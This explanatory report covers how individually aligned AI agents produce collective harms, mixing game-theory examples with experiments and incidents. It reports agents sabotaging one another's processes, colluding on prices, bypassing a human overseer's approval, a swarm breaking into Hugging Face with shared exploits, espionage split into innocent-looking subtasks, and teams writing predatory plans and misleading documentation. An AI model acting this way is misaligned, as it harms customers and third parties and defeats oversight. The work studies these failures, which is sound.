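# How individually well-behaved AI agents can produce harmful collective outcomes: depleted commons, information cascades and races to the bottom

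## Individual alignment, collective outcomes and the game theory behind them

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to get jobs through a shared queue on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded the queue with automated requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

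No agent had been told to block the queue. Cooperative AI, a young branch of AI research, studies cases like this and other cooperation problems among AI systems and people. Economists and political scientists worked out decades ago how sensible individual choices can add up to a result that nobody wants. With AI agents, the open question is how much of the harm comes from the situation they act in and how much from faults in the agents that testing one alone would miss.

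### Agents, principals and outcomes

An agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Most agents in recent experiments run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and plans again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

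Agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what each other does or knows. They can do this by sending messages, editing the same file or using the same queue. Agents can therefore harm one another's work even if they never message each other.

Individual alignment means that an agent, examined alone, does what its principal intends and follows accepted norms. A collective outcome is the combined result of all the agents' actions, judged by its effect on everyone concerned, including people outside the group. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that assessment has to start from the purpose of the whole system, because components that each have good effects do not always produce a good effect together.

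Other definitions are in use. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) applies the term "collective misalignment" to a group that ends up supporting one opinion when it would have settled on the opposite one had it started evenly split. This is useful to measure, but it differs from harm, since leaving the default position doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, and a group that keeps to it can still hurt people.

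### Three senses of "aligned"

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "aligned", which researchers use in at least three senses.

An agent can be aligned in the sense that it obeys its own principal, but what a person types can differ from what they want. In Anthropic's example, an order to buy new shoes carries unspoken limits on size and price. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an agent that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends, and reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that extremely literal obedience is undesirable. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call alignment with the principal's values and preferences the "thin" sense of the term, and consider it the dominant one today.

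An agent can also be aligned in the sense that it follows general norms, whoever gives the orders. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this sense. Developers train models to follow specifications for ethical behaviour, and the paper measures how far single agents and teams depart from them.

AI agents can follow their instructions diligently while badly violating norms. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to port the same server software, each to a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. Over four hours, the copies pursued their tasks by disabling one another's accounts, killing one another's processes and planting code that posed as a rival's. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of the runs with the newer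 Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

The most demanding sense of alignment is concern for everyone the agent's actions affect. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) uses the term "social value alignment" for systems that embody principles the people affected would widely endorse. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) makes the same distinction in economic terms, between direct alignment with the operator and social alignment, where the system also weighs benefits and costs for all other members of society.

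*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes developers' choice between these senses as whether to consider the user alone or also other people's goals and well-being. It cites a compromise from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in which society sets broad bounds and users choose freely within them. Like the definition of individual alignment given above, that compromise combines obedience with norm-keeping. Neither requires an agent to weigh a stranger's interests against its principal's when no norm applies. Much of what follows concerns such cases.

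The ambiguity also affects how to read the experiments. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that individual alignment does not guarantee aligned behaviour in a group. But it concedes that the studies behind this claim use different notions of alignment, and that none shows its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

### Four agents and a safety check

Agents that each serve their own client faithfully can leave every client worse off. Suppose four companies use the same software component, and each has an agent looking after its interests. An agent can run a safety check on the component and publish the result. Publishing costs the agent's own client 1 unit of money, and the result is worth 0.5 units to each of the four clients, including the agent's own.

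If *k* of the other three agents publish, a client gets 0.5(*k* + 1) − 1 if their own agent also publishes and 0.5*k* if it stays silent.

| Other agents that publish | Client's payoff if its agent publishes | Client's payoff if its agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

In every row, an agent gets its client exactly 0.5 more by staying silent than by publishing. So four agents that each look after their own client all stay silent, and each client gets 0. If all four had published, each client would have received 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.

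Universal silence is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. An agent that published alone would lower its client's payoff from 0 to −0.5. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, and here every client would do better if all the agents published. But universal publication is not an equilibrium, because any one agent could raise its client's payoff from 1 to 1.5 by not publishing.

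The trouble comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and so is missing from the actor's own calculation. One published check is worth 2 in total and costs 1, but 1.5 of the 2 goes to clients whom the publishing agent does not serve. *Aligned with Whom* defines an AI system as creating an externality when it affects others without their agreement and without compensation. If each of the other three clients paid 0.2 for the check, publishing would leave the agent's own client 0.1 better off, and the agent would publish.

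A social dilemma is a situation in which each party's selfish incentive diverges from the collective good. With *n* agents, a cost *c* for each check and a benefit *b* to each client, this example is a dilemma whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, meaning that a check costs more than it returns to the client who pays for it but less than it returns to all the clients together. The collective loss grows with the group. With a hundred agents and the same cost and benefit, each agent would still save its own client only 0.5 by skipping the check, but if they all skipped it, every client would forgo a payoff of 49.

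The senses of "aligned" now lead to different behavior. Agents that obey their own principals don't publish their safety checks. What norm-observing agents do depends on what the norms cover. Rules against lying and sabotage change nothing, since withholding a check breaks neither, but a rule requiring agents to publish safety checks solves the problem. Agents with equal concern for all four clients publish regardless of what the others do, because each published check adds 1 to the total. They don't need to be perfectly impartial. If an agent gives each other client's gain a weight *w* relative to its own client's, publishing is worthwhile when 0.5 + 1.5*w* exceeds 1, or when *w* is above one third.

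Building public-spirited agents would not remove the dilemma, because the payoffs in the table also apply to clients choosing which agent to buy. Whatever agents the other three clients have, the self-serving agent earns its client 0.5 more than the public-spirited one.

The example is a structural failure, meaning a collective harm that would persist even if every agent pursued its own objective perfectly. None of the four agents miscalculates, and a smarter agent would make the same decision. A hidden individual flaw, by contrast, is a defect in each agent that causes harm only when agents interact, so tests of single agents miss it. For example, an agent that believes whatever other agents report will pass any test in which no other agent reports anything. Retraining the agents can fix a hidden flaw, but fixing a structural failure requires changing the payoffs, the rules or the objectives.

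Real situations are rarely this simple. The four agents choose once, cannot talk, and cannot reward or punish each other. Relaxing any of these assumptions can change what a sensible agent does.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Later researchers most often start from the classification in a Cooperative AI Foundation technical report by Hammond and colleagues. The report sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

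Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same objective. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 whose shared objective was to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy further on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which the researchers specified as pulling over to the left. Either rule works when all drivers follow it, but the two models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

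In this scheme, conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could be changed to make some party better off without making another worse off. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. The outcome in which all four agents stay silent qualifies, because every client would get 1 instead of 0 if all four published. The definition covers waste but not unfairness, so a single free-rider among three publishers does not qualify, because its client already gets 1.5 and any other combination of choices would give that client less.

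Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually secret, at the expense of somebody outside the group. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on explicit minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. This outcome met the sellers' objectives but left customers worse off, so an assessment of collective outcomes has to include people outside the group. Remedies also carry a risk, because the ability to make and keep agreements that would rescue the four clients also allows agents to fix prices.

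Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. But they warn that greater capability may worsen conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the desired result.

Depletion of a common resource and races to the bottom both count as conflict, and Hammond and colleagues name both in their definition. An overloaded queue also counts if each agent wants its own jobs served first. Not every paper uses the terms this way. In the experiment reported in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), each withdrawal serves one agent's current demand, but together the withdrawals run down a shared reserve. The paper calls this a "coordination failure", although by the definitions above it is conflict wherever the agents' objectives differ.

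Cascades of error are harder to classify. The three failure modes assume agents that pursue their objectives competently, and Hammond and colleagues treat failures of competence separately, under seven "risk factors" that can contribute to any of the modes. One of these, network effects, includes errors that grow as they pass from agent to agent and failures that many similar agents share. Their case study of falsehoods spreading through a chain of AI rewrites is listed under network effects and information asymmetries, and under none of the three modes. An information cascade, in which each agent finds it reasonable to copy earlier choices and ignore its own evidence, probably belongs under these risk factors too. It could also be classed as miscoordination, since the agents may all share the goal of finding the right answer, but that label would obscure the mechanism, which depends on what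 the agents learn from one another and little on what they want.

### Why the question has become practical

Until recently such examples were mostly exercises for theorists, and deliberately connected systems of agents remain uncommon. Reid and colleagues, who spoke with companies in mid-2026, conclude that organisations have plenty of agents but rarely design them to coordinate, except in coding tools that start several worker agents on parts of one task. They also find that agents of different principals encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and that consumers' personal agents appear as "users" of companies' services. Nobody designed these encounters, so they are less likely to have been tested.

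Market operators face the same issue. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market, where traders bet on future events and prices combine what they know. If AI agents fill the market and herd toward early signals, the operator gets a price that reflects very little of the agents' information, even though each agent may be competent at its own objective.

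Copying adds to the problem. Training a leading model is enormously expensive and duplicating it is cheap, so developers spread the cost over many instances, potentially millions according to Hammond and colleagues. Many agents that meet as strangers and work for different principals will therefore be copies of the same model. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one specification can then recur identically across a whole population of agents, which has no parallel in a workforce of employees who think independently.

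## Why well-behaved agents do not guarantee a well-behaved group

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, and their customers then run many of them together. This practice assumes that if each agent is safe, the group is safe. The assumption holds for some properties. If no agent ever deletes a file, the group never deletes a file. But the assumption fails when the outcome depends on how the agents' actions combine. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that a group can lack a safety property that all its members have, and can have a dangerous capability that none of them has.

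One reason is that agents may serve principals with conflicting interests, like the four agents that did not share their safety checks. A single agent can face such a conflict too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties that may all have a claim on one agent's behaviour. Deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance. Two agents can each have good reason to decide differently, and then work against each other.

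Agents may also lack the information that would make them stop. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used its model Claude for cyber espionage. Anderson recounts that the hackers used Claude to split the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. An agent that sees only its own subtask has no evident reason to refuse it.

Agents that behave identically can also fail together. Suppose a reviewing agent misses one dangerous change in ten. Three reviewers that err independently will all miss a given dangerous change one time in a thousand, but three copies that err on the same changes will still miss one in ten. Testing a single reviewer gives the same result in both cases. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different model family.

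Finally, a group may have several equilibria and settle on a bad one, even if its members are well informed and want the same thing. The stag hunt, described below, is the standard example. A group can also do badly when there is only one equilibrium and no one makes a mistake, as a well-known traffic puzzle shows.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess noticed that adding a road to a network can slow all the traffic on it. Suppose 4,000 travellers drive from the same start to the same destination, each with a navigation agent that picks the fastest route. The northern route begins with a narrow road, which takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* travellers use it, and continues on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has identical roads in the reverse order.

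The traffic splits evenly. With 2,000 travellers on each route, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody gains by switching.

Now the government builds a free link between the midpoints of the two routes that takes no time to cross. A traveller can drive the northern narrow road, cross over and finish on the southern narrow road. The first person to try this takes about 40 minutes instead of 65. This route is the fastest whatever the others do, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes even with all 4,000 travellers on it, while a wide road always takes 45. So every agent chooses it, and every trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to an old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does.

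Every agent in this example serves its traveller perfectly and is right about the traffic. Testing one agent alone would be misleading because, on an empty network, the link cuts the trip from 45 minutes to almost nothing.

The best plan for the enlarged network sends 500 travellers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes. Each narrow road then takes 22.5 minutes, so the link's users need 45 minutes and everyone else needs 67.5, for an average of 64.7. At equilibrium, the average trip takes about 1.24 times as long.

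Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if delays rise linearly with traffic and each traveller is a negligible part of it, the total travel time when all travellers take their own fastest route is at most 4/3 of the minimum. A 1920 example by the economist Arthur Pigou reaches this limit. One road always takes an hour. The other takes an hour if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Everyone takes the second road, since it is never slower, so every trip takes 60 minutes. If half of them took each road, the trips would take 60 and 30 minutes, or 45 on average.

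The bound assumes that delays are linear and that no single traveller noticeably affects them. If the delay on Pigou's second road rises with the tenth power of its share of the traffic, the ratio is about 3.5, and steeper curves raise it without limit. Even with linear delays, the worst-case ratio rises to 2.5 when individual travellers are large enough to affect the delay noticeably.

### The stag hunt

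The travellers in Braess's example have separate goals. Agents that share a single goal avoid that problem, but they can still do badly.

In the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters choose what to hunt without talking to each other. Catching a stag takes both of them and yields 10 units of food, which they split equally. Either can catch a hare alone, which yields 3 units. Suppose both hunters care only about the total amount of food.

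| Total food | Second hunter hunts stag | Second hunter hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter hunts stag | 10 | 3 |
| First hunter hunts hare | 3 | 6 |

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium because a hunter who switched to hares alone would cut the total from 10 to 3. Hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to the stag alone would cut the total from 6 to 3. The difficulty is in reaching the best plan, which is stable once the hunters adopt it. In Braess's example, by contrast, travellers would abandon the best plan as soon as they could.

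A hunter's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability *p*, joining in yields the pair 3 + 7*p* on average, and hunting hares yields 6 − 3*p*. The stag is the better choice when *p* is above 0.3. Hunters who cared only about their own share would need *p* to be above 0.6, because the stag would give them 5*p* on average and a hare a certain 3. Sharing a goal halves the confidence they need, but that doesn't help two hunters who have seen each other bring home hares every day. They can still switch to the stag by making a credible promise to each other, without changing their goals or the payoffs.

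### Agents that wait alone but act together

A similar problem affects corrigibility, which is an agent's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) offered a reason why an agent might accept oversight voluntarily. The agent can take an action at once, wait for a human to approve it, or switch itself off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, but waiting is worth 5 if the human can tell whether the action is good or bad, because the human will block a bad one. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore does better to wait.

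*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents can fail to wait for an overseer's approval when several of them share that overseer. The overseer is more likely to approve better actions but can always make a mistake. An agent therefore waits only if the value it expects from an action is close enough to zero, given its uncertainty. If it expects the action to be worth *μ*, with standard deviation *σ*, it waits when |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*), where *β* measures how erratic the overseer is. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, it waits when *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

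In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one marketing manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the firm earns the average of what each would earn alone, weighted by those shares. Both agents have the same goal, the firm's profit, but they disagree about which campaign would make money. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if run alone and the other's to lose 0.48.

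If the other agent is switched off, each agent prefers to wait, expecting 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. If both are active and both wait, they expect 0.39 and 0.40. But the first agent can raise its expectation to 0.41 by launching immediately. The second then expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. In the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both bypass the manager and expect −0.10 and 0.10. By their own estimates, both would have done better if both had waited. They launch because, if one agent waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

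Agrawal and colleagues also prove that agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The argument extends to any number of agents. But small departures from this condition can change how an agent behaves. Suppose an agent waits because it expects its action to be worth 0.4, which is below its threshold for acting. If the two actions together are worth an extra 0.15, then once the other agent acts, the first agent's action is worth 0.55, which is above the threshold, and it stops waiting.

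In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each nation gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. This is a stag hunt, and each system should wait only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait.

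These results concern idealised agents that choose simultaneously, cannot talk and don't revise their beliefs on learning that the other disagrees. In the advertising example, each agent also has only a very slight preference for waiting when alone, though Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many other ways of combining payoffs. The more important limit is that these agents wait only because they calculate that waiting gives a higher payoff. An agent trained to wait for approval regardless of payoff would also wait when other agents are present. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), examined what an agent must believe about the game and about human rationality to keep deferring when it faces an adversary, but it covered only special cases.

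### Would an agent that cared about everyone hold back?

One objection is that an agent that cared about everyone would hold back when its action harmed the group. On this view, an agent that doesn't hold back wasn't properly aligned, so the failure is individual.

For Braess's paradox, the objection is right. When all 4,000 travellers use the link, one who returns to an old route loses 5 minutes but eases congestion on a narrow road, which saves the others about 40 minutes in total. An agent would make this switch if it gave other people's time more than an eighth of the weight it gave its own traveller's. One agent doing so would save only a net 35 minutes out of a total of 320,000, but if all the agents gave everyone's time equal weight, traffic would settle into the best plan, which averages 64.7 minutes. As with the four agents and their safety checks, concern for others prevents harm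 that comes from an externality, provided that the agents can see the externality and enough of them care.

But the objection relies on the most demanding sense of "aligned", in which an agent cares about everyone its actions affect. Few users would want a navigation agent that met this standard by sending them on a slower route to benefit strangers.

Even complete concern for others is sometimes not enough. The hunters in the table care only about the total, and they can still end up with hares. A caring hunter who expects the other to go after hares should do the same, because doing their part in the best joint plan would then cut the total from 6 to 3. The advertising agents already share a goal, and more benevolence would not settle their disagreement about which campaign makes money. A Claude agent working on one fragment of an espionage campaign could care about everyone and still not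 realise that it was harming anyone. These agents need communication, shared information or a common rule.

The objection still matters when interpreting evidence, because when a group of real agents does harm, the cause may be defects in the individual agents.

### Three checks for reading an experiment

A harmful group outcome shows that well-behaved agents can fail together only if the agents were acceptable when tested alone. Otherwise, the group may only have multiplied a fault that was already visible. In 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson reports that the agents used exploits that others had shared on a hidden message board, and that one justified continuing the attack by saying that its peers were doing it. But he adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they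 were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring and used models with reduced refusals of cyber tasks. The incident is good evidence that peers can make misbehaving agents more dangerous, but much weaker evidence that they corrupt well-behaved ones.

The comparison with a lone agent also has to be fair. In a pilot study, *Differences in Alignment Behaviour between Single-Agent and Multi-Agent AI Systems*, either one agent or a team of three had to keep ten survivors of a simulated plane crash alive. The team's members contradicted one another about who had died. However, a separate language model narrated events to each agent, and the researchers suspect that its inconsistent accounts caused the contradictions. With three runs per condition, they couldn't distinguish a group effect from chance or a quirk of the setup.

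An outcome is a collective failure only if a better joint outcome was feasible. Before the link opened, Braess's travellers needed 65 minutes each, and no other division between the two routes would have lowered the average, so this was congestion but not a collective failure. After the link opened, they needed 80 minutes each, which was a collective failure because they could have averaged 64.7 minutes on the same roads.

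A failure is structural, rather than the result of hidden individual flaws, if agents that pursued their own goals ideally would have caused the same harm. Braess's paradox is structural because perfect navigation agents would still produce the 80-minute trips. Credulous agents that spread a false report have a hidden flaw, because better agents with the same goals would not have spread it. The stag hunt falls in between, since ideal agents might end up at either equilibrium. The distinction also matters for depletion of a shared resource, which either short-sightedness or incentives can cause, and for cascades of error among agents that all want the truth.

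Researchers can't build ideal agents, but they can replace a model with a better one and keep everything else the same. If the harm disappears, a flaw in the old model probably caused it. If the harm remains, the result is harder to interpret, because the new model may have the same flaw.

### Single agents against "AI organizations"

Shen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in April 2026 by giving 12 tasks both to single agents and to "AI organizations", their term for teams of agents that have different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. In the main results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 played every role. All members of a team worked for the same client, so conflicts between clients cannot explain a difference between the team and the single agent.

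In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants answering a client's request for a business plan. Each request drew on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wanted higher lending profits and mentioned that its most profitable customers often included poor and minority households that kept refinancing their loans. The lender Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. The team's managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

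The other two tasks involved writing software. The first program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The second had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them. A project manager divided the work among coding agents, which approved one another's changes.

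The researchers scored the software by running it. Views and low costs counted as business value, while misinformation and missed sepsis cases lowered the ethics score. For the proposals, they averaged the ratings of seven language models. The ethics rating, from 1 to 7, covered eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, so "ethics" here means following the developer's own specification. The business rating followed a rubric from consulting competitions. The researchers converted all scores to a 0-to-1 scale.

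With Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than single agents. Shen and colleagues report that for the bank's request, the single agent scored 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' financial health. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and sending them automatic refinancing offers, and it included paperwork to defend the practice to regulators.

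Refusals earn top marks for ethics, but they explain only part of the gap between single agents and teams. Leaving them out reduced the gap across the consultancy tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale. Shen and colleagues also asked human raters to judge 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out, without telling the raters which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the language models gave them 0.85 and 0.42.

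Judging by the transcripts, the teams seem to have gone wrong because agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed their part without considering the ethics of the plan. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked likely misinformation higher. False stories made up 88% of the top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for the single agent, whose program also exceeded the assignment's 5% limit.

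The gap depended heavily on the model. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5, from Shen and colleagues' regression.

| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
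| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In consultancy and sepsis treatment, Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gaps between single agents and teams, although the division of labour stayed the same. Changing the number of agents (from 3 to 16) and the chain of command across 90 consultancies also made little difference. Both results point to a hidden individual flaw in Opus 4.1, which behaved well when it saw the whole problem but let ethical concerns drop when it saw only part of it. In news recommendation, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by about 0.21 each, so the gap did not change. That gap may be a structural effect of dividing the work or a flaw that both models share.

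Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had none, because its single agents already scored poorly on ethics. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send correctly formatted emails. The human check is also limited because the raters were crowdworkers and only one judged each proposal. The researchers designed every task to set business goals against ethics, so the gaps don't measure how often teams in ordinary use behave worse than a single agent would.

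## How a shared resource gets depleted

Agents that never communicate can still harm one another by drawing on the same supply. A common-pool resource is a limited resource open to many users, where whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. Fisheries, pastures and groundwater are the classic examples, and *Draining the Energy Commons* adds computing capacity and emergency reserves. A resource that renews itself has a sustainable yield, the amount that users can take each round without reducing the stock.

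### Five agents and one pool

Suppose five agents draw on a pool that holds at most 100 units. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 units per round, they leave 50, which grows back to 100, and they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, the pool runs out in the third round.

| Round | Stock at the start | Total taken | Left over | Stock after growth |
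|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with a total of 32 units. If they had taken 10 a round, each would have had 40 after four rounds and 10 more in every round after that.

Each agent is tempted to take more because the whole group shares the resulting loss. Once the agents leave 50 units or fewer, taking an extra unit gives the taker 1 now but leaves the group with 2 fewer next round. If the five share that loss equally, the taker loses only 0.4 and comes out 0.6 ahead, while the other four lose 1.6 between them. When all five take an extra unit, each gains 1 and loses 2. This is the same kind of externality as in the safety-check example, except that the loss comes later.

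Watching one agent would not reveal the danger. When four agents take 12 units each, the remaining 52 are enough to refill the pool every time, but a fifth agent taking the same amount depletes it. Harvesting the full sustainable yield also leaves no room for error. If five agents normally take 10 units each and one takes an extra unit just once, the pool starts the following rounds at 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, so by the seventh round it can no longer supply them.

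### When demand exceeds growth

The usual model of a fishery is logistic, since few living things keep doubling until they hit a ceiling. A stock *S* grows each round by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *K* is the largest stock the environment can hold and *r* is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is low when there are few fish to breed or when the stock is crowded near *K*. It peaks at *rK*/4 when *S* = *K*/2, so a harvest of more than *rK*/4 per round cannot be sustained.

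With *K* = 100 and *r* = 0.8, growth peaks at 20 units a round, when the stock is 50. Users can harvest 15 units a round indefinitely from a stock of 75, because it grows by 15 each round. If the stock falls slightly below 75, it grows by more than 15 and recovers. A stock of 25 also grows by 15, but if it falls slightly, it grows by less than 15 and the same harvest drives it to zero. Whether users can keep harvesting 15 units a round therefore depends on how much stock earlier users left.

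Suppose instead that users take 22 units a round, starting from a stock of 50. The stock falls by only 2 in the first round, which looks harmless. But each fall reduces the next round's growth, so the losses get larger. The stock drops by more than 12 in the eleventh round and can't meet demand in the twelfth. Taking 20 units a round would have kept the stock at 50. When demand exceeds peak growth, some users have to go short, but the stock survives if users cut back while it is still productive.

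### One owner or many

An owner has a reason to limit harvesting that users lack under open access, where nobody owns or regulates the resource. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most problems of overfishing to the sea's resources yielding no economic rent, which is the surplus over the cost of harvesting them. Any surplus attracts more boats until it is gone.

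Suppose that each boat in the logistic fishery above catches 1% of the stock per round and costs the equivalent of 0.25 units of fish to run. With *E* boats, the stock settles at 100 − 1.25*E*. Under open access, boats keep arriving until each catches only 0.25 units, which happens at 60 boats, when the stock is down to 25. Together they catch 15 units and spend 15. A sole owner would run 30 boats and keep the stock at 62.5. Those boats would catch 18.75 units and spend 7.5, so half as many boats would catch a quarter more fish. The owner keeps the stock above the most productive level of 50 because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful.

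Kang estimates the difference with a model of the world's fisheries. In the model, replacing open access with a single planner raises the average long-run fish stock by 88%, but raises the present value of global welfare by only 0.11%. The welfare gain is probably so small because fish make up little of what the world consumes.

### Patience

An agent that looks far enough ahead may hold back for purely selfish reasons. Suppose each of the five agents values a unit in the next round at *γ* times a unit now, and the other four always take 10. The fifth can take 10 a round forever, which is worth 10/(1 − *γ*), or empty the pool at once and take 60. Holding back is better if *γ* is above 5/6, or about 0.83. The 0.6 gain from taking an extra unit disappears because the others no longer share the loss. They keep taking 10 regardless, so the agent must make up the missing 2 units itself or lose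 the pool.

A sole owner who can take either 50 a round or 100 at once preserves the pool whenever *γ* is above 0.5. Comparing this threshold with the one for a shared pool separates two causes of depletion, impatience and sharing. Agents with a *γ* of 0.4 are so impatient that each would empty even a pool of its own. If their principals care about the long run, this impatience is a hidden individual flaw, and an experimenter can expose it by giving one agent a whole pool. Agents with a *γ* of 0.7 would pass that test but still empty a shared pool.

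Even very patient agents can deplete the resource. If four of the five agents try to take everything, they will also take whatever the fifth leaves, so the fifth gains nothing by holding back. As in the stag hunt, restraint and rushing to take everything are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the agents expect each other to do.

*Draining the Energy Commons* calculates what four self-interested users would do with a shared energy reserve that regrows logistically. In the two scarcity cases, their demand exceeded the reserve's peak growth by 10% and 20%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the users cut back enough to keep the reserve at or above its most productive level. At 0.90, they let it fall short of that level by an average of 36% and 58%, respectively. The method finds only approximate equilibria among users who follow fixed rules, but it shows that self-interested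 users can avoid depletion without any government.

### The fish war

Even when rivals avoid depleting a resource, they can waste most of its value. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same waters and take account of each other's decisions. If they leave a stock of *R*, measured as a fraction of the unfished stock, it becomes *R*^α next season, with *α* below 1. Each country discounts the next season by a factor *β* and values its catch by the logarithm, so a 1% increase in the catch is always worth the same.

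*Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) restates the solution. With *a* standing for *αβ*, a single planner takes the share 1 − *a* of the stock each season, while two rivals each take (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a*), or 2(1 − *a*)/(2 − *a*) together. At *a* = 0.9, the planner takes 10% and the rivals together take about 18%. The rivals take more because a fish left in the sea is worth less to each of them than to the planner, since the other country will catch part of what it grows into.

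The rivals take a larger share of the stock than the planner, but they soon catch less fish. With *α* = 0.92 and *β* at about 0.978, the stock settles at 30% of its unfished level under the planner and at 10% under the rivals, who together then land about 40% less fish per season. More rivals deplete the stock further. Extending the calculation to *n* countries gives a combined share of *n*(1 − *a*)/(*n*(1 − *a*) + *a*), which at *a* = 0.9 is 36% for five countries and 92% for a hundred.

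Patience doesn't solve this problem. As *a* approaches 1, everyone takes less, but the two countries' combined share approaches twice the planner's. Neither country is short-sighted or mistaken about the stock, so the overfishing comes from the structure of the game.

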